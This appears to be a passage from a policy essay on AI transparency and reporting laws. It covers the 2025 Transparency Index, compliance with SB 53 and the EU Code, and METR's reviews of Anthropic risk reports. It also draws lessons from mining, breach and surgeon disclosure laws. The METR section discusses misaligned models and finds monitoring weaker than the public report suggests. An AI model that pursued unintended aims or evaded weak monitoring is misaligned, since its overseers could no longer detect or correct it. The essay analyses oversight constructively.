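*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured public disclosure by 13 companies. It scored each company's flagship model on 100 indicators, such as whether the developer discloses its training compute, its main sources of data and who tested the model before release. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image-model developer Midjourney each scored 14.

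| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

The fall since 2024 was probably smaller than it looks. Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators and added companies, so the two averages are not fully comparable. In 2024 every company in the Index also submitted its own transparency report, revealing new information on about 17 indicators on average. In 2025 Wan and colleagues had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral. But some companies did withdraw information, such as AI21 Labs, which disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

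The results for individual subjects are more useful than the total. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and model use and its effects. Most published safety evaluations, but often without enough detail to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, and a model trained on the test questions will get an inflated score. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their models' risks or any steps to reduce them.

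In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed much more than the rest, and earned around five times as many points for disclosing the inputs to training, such as data and compute. One explanation is that business customers ask for this information before they buy, while consumers do not. If so, a legal duty to disclose would matter most for popular consumer products. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the subjects where it is weakest.

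The Index provides little evidence yet about whether the laws work. When it was published, the EU's duties had applied for only a few months and California's had not started. Signatories to the Code of Practice scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about usage policies, but companies that sign a voluntary code may have been more open to begin with. Mistral signed the whole Code and still lost 37 points, ending up in the bottom group. It could do this without breaching the Code, because most of what signatories must report goes to the AI Office in confidence. A high score doesn't mean that a model is safe, since a company can get points for disclosing its water use and its organisation chart.

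#### Compliance with the new laws

The evidence on compliance with SB 53 and the Code consists mostly of individual cases. A year after the EU duty to publish a summary of training data began, the AI Office was still writing to companies that had not published one, although it is one of the simplest documents the Act requires. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident. These cases show that developers sometimes fail to comply, but not how often, because the authorities hold most of the relevant documents and have published very little about them.

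Anthropic has a voluntary safety policy and a separate "frontier compliance framework" that it wrote to meet its legal duties. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of Encode called the framework weaker than the policy and objected that it contains no binding provisions on internal use of models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

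If Calvin's description is right, this is a predictable response to SB 53, which penalises a large developer for breaking its framework but not for promising little in it. A cautious company therefore has a reason to put its ambitious promises elsewhere. This is still better than having no enforceable promises, but the framework that officials can enforce may understate both what the company does and what could reasonably be asked of it. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements would reduce the problem.

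### What expert readers found

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports with access to nonpublic material. These reviews are the best available evidence on what confidential reporting adds, but they cover only one company, which invited them.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were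 one.

The reviewers had the internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is close to a direct comparison of publication and confidential reporting, since the same people could see both versions. The AI Office would have a chance of reaching the same view because it can demand nearly everything, while California would not because it gets only the published documents and a summary.

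A single review is limited evidence. This one was fairly quick, and the reviewers worked only from the report, without checking Anthropic's underlying data. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments.

Two other reviews concern the risk that AI could automate research and development. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this claim. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

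A threshold is meant to trigger further precautions, so whether a model has crossed it can matter more than the overall verdict of "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also changed the threshold for automated AI research. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but an official who compared only the February and August conclusions would not notice the change. Few outsiders will compare the full documents, since the August one has 186 pages.

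#### Access does not settle the interpretation

In November METR published a deeper assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From mid-August to late October, its staff had access to internal data and interviewed employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

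METR's staff disagreed among themselves even with what METR called unprecedented access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain too. An authority would face the same difficulty with less time. If a team needs 11 weeks to study one question at one company, studying it at ten companies every year would take 110 weeks of work, which would require more than two such teams. The AI Office's small safety unit could do this for a few subjects at most.

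Readers of the published assessment also cannot see most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining the speed-up would help others go faster and so increase the risk.

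His argument is reasonable for this subject, and it suggests that a trusted reader could be useful between the company and the public. This arrangement depends on the reader's independence. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but it accepts free access to the companies' models, which it uses in its research. A company could also stop inviting METR, whereas a government with a legal right to the same evidence would not need an invitation.

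METR had more freedom in an earlier exercise, which ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026 and assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR was able to state that, apart from the exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes periodic assessments of a whole company as much more promising for misalignment risks than reports on a single model at its release. The EU's model reports are of the latter type. The American internal-use summaries are better timed but contain far less.

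### Whether anyone acts

Information about AI incidents led to government action in 2026. After the Hugging Face breach became public, Newsom ordered proposals for a stronger law and received them within four months, California sued OpenAI, and the Commission began asking questions. But most of this followed from disclosures by victims, researchers and the companies themselves. Officials do respond to dramatic public events, but it is unclear whether they would respond to an undramatic confidential report.

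There is some reason to doubt that reporting improves oversight, because it gives people the chance to object but doesn't make them do so. Mowshowitz read OpenAI's system card for its Astra model as a clear warning that things were going badly wrong, and the card's lead writer, Robinson, later left in protest. If Mowshowitz is right, most readers did nothing with a public warning. Others might say that they weighed the risks and found them acceptable, which is also a legitimate outcome of disclosure.

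Turning evidence into new rules is also slow in California. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, SB 53 originally gave the Attorney General power to make rules, but the final version removed it. If incident reports revealed a common flaw, the state's Department of Technology would have to recommend a change, a legislator would have to write a bill, and the governor would have to sign it. The Carnegie report's argument that current reports will improve future rules depends on someone having the power to write those rules reasonably quickly. New York will be a better test of the argument because its regulator can issue rules itself.

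Kolt and colleagues thought an agency receiving reports would need information security, technical competence, legal authority and independence. No existing agency clearly has all four. The AI Office has too few staff, and CAISI has too little legal authority. California's emergency agency knows how to respond to disasters but has little power to prevent them.

### Mandatory disclosure in other industries

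Supporters of AI reporting often cite older industries. Kolt and colleagues present aviation, healthcare and finance as precedents but give no measurements of what reporting achieved there. Economists have measured the effects of some disclosure laws elsewhere, usually by comparing firms or states subject to a new requirement with similar ones that were not.

The most encouraging result comes from mining. In 2010 Congress required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already on a government website, so the law only made them more visible. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners didn't have to meet this requirement.

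Data breach laws, which require companies to tell people when someone has stolen their personal information, had a smaller effect. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used differences in when American states adopted these laws to estimate their effect on identity theft between 2002 and 2009.

Report cards on surgeons did harm, at least at first. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates after heart bypass surgery for each hospital and surgeon. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared older heart patients in those states with patients elsewhere between 1987 and 1994. The published rates partly accounted for how ill patients were, but surgeons could still improve their scores by avoiding the hardest cases.

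| Duty | Measured effect | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mine-safety records in financial reports | Injuries fell 13% and safety citations 11%; labour productivity fell 0.9% | Investors paid more attention to safety |
| Notice of data breaches | Identity theft caused by breaches fell 6.1% | Victims could protect themselves, and companies wanted to avoid sending notices |
| Death rates of heart surgeons | Worse health and higher spending, especially for sicker patients | Surgeons and hospitals selected healthier patients for surgery |

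Dranove and colleagues found one benefit, that patients ended up at hospitals better suited to their condition, but it did not outweigh the harm to the sickest. They limited their conclusion to the short run because doctors and the people who calculate the scores might both improve with time.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

The mining result depended on facts that the companies had not produced. Government inspectors issue the citations at American mines, and the disclosure law made owners repeat what the inspectors had found. Frontier developers mostly report on their own tests. For AI, the closest equivalent would be to publish the findings of an outside evaluator or regulator, including those the developer disliked.

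Who read the reports also mattered. Stock prices and the holdings of investment funds suggested that investors had started to notice safety. This may soon be relevant to AI, because several frontier developers belong to listed companies and Anthropic was preparing in November 2026 to sell shares to the public. Requiring listed developers to tell investors about serious incidents might have more effect than a notice on a web page that few people visit. Such a rule would not cover private companies, and investors would care about a catastrophe only as far as it might cost them money.

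Breach notices worked partly because recipients could act on them, for example by watching their bank accounts. A company whose systems an AI agent has entered could also act on a notice, as could the owner of software in which a model has found a flaw. A quick warning would help them more than a thorough report to a regulator, but the AI reporting laws mostly do not provide for such warnings. By contrast, ordinary people can do almost nothing with the news that a model might help somebody build a biological weapon.

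The surgeons' case is the most worrying for AI, because a developer controls its results even more than a surgeon controls a patient list. It can choose easier tests, run them with less effort or leave a subject untested. If the public and officials judge companies by their reported scores, the company that tests most thoroughly for dangerous abilities will appear the most dangerous. An authority can reduce this problem by setting some of the tests itself and asking how hard the testers tried.

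Some features of frontier AI have no good parallel in these studies. The economists had thousands of mines or patients, and harm was common enough to count. With about ten developers and rare disasters, nobody will be able to measure the effect in the same way. Suppose a reporting law cut serious AI incidents by 13%, as in mining. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5% significance level, a simple before-and-after comparison of counts would need about

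2.8² × (1 + 0.87) ÷ 0.13² ≈ 870

incidents in the period before the law. At one incident a month, that is 72 years of records, followed by another 72 years under the law. Changes in the models themselves would swamp the comparison long before then. Evidence on AI reporting will therefore have to come from the separate links, for example by checking what share of known incidents developers reported, or how often an outside test contradicts a developer's own.

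The small number of developers also makes it easier for an authority to get to know each company well, compare its reports over time and meet the people who wrote them. The authority can follow up every serious incident, which no mine inspector or health department could do.

### What reporting can do alone

Some oversight tasks need little more than a report, but others need an authority or an outsider to do something the developer cannot do for itself.

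| Task | Is reporting enough? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Find out who is training the largest models | Mostly | Occasional checks against records of chips and cloud use |
| Notice that the same failure is happening at several companies | Yes, if near misses count | People to read and compare the reports |
| Learn whether a developer followed its own framework | No | An auditor with access to internal records |
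| Find dangerous abilities that the developer missed | No | Independent tests, with safeguards off and enough time |
| Discover an incident that the developer hid or never noticed | No | Whistleblowers, victims, or a search of the developer's logs |
| Keep a dangerous model from doing harm | No | Legal power to delay, restrict or withdraw it |

Reporting is worthwhile for the purposes in the first two rows. A government that doesn't know who is training frontier models cannot decide whom to question, and a company may not be able to see patterns that span several companies. Simple notifications and short incident reports serve these purposes cheaply, though Kolt and colleagues are right that someone has to pay for staff to read them. The thresholds for reporting would also have to change as training becomes more efficient.

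For the other tasks, a report is mainly useful for showing where to look. Testers can learn which abilities worry the developer, and auditors can find specific promises to check. Reporting also makes false statements riskier, because a later test, leak or lawsuit may contradict them. The benefit depends on how likely that is. If a company saves $10 million by hiding a problem, SB 53's $1 million penalty alone will not deter it, even if discovery is certain. EU law allows a $600 million fine for a large enough company, and with a fine that size, a 2% chance of discovery and punishment would be enough in principle.

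The AI Office can order a developer to withdraw a model, but it may not get the model report until the day of release or later. A late order still works if the model runs on the developer's own servers, since the developer can switch it off, but not if people have already downloaded the weights. To prevent a release of weights, an authority needs the test results before release and enough time to run some tests of its own.
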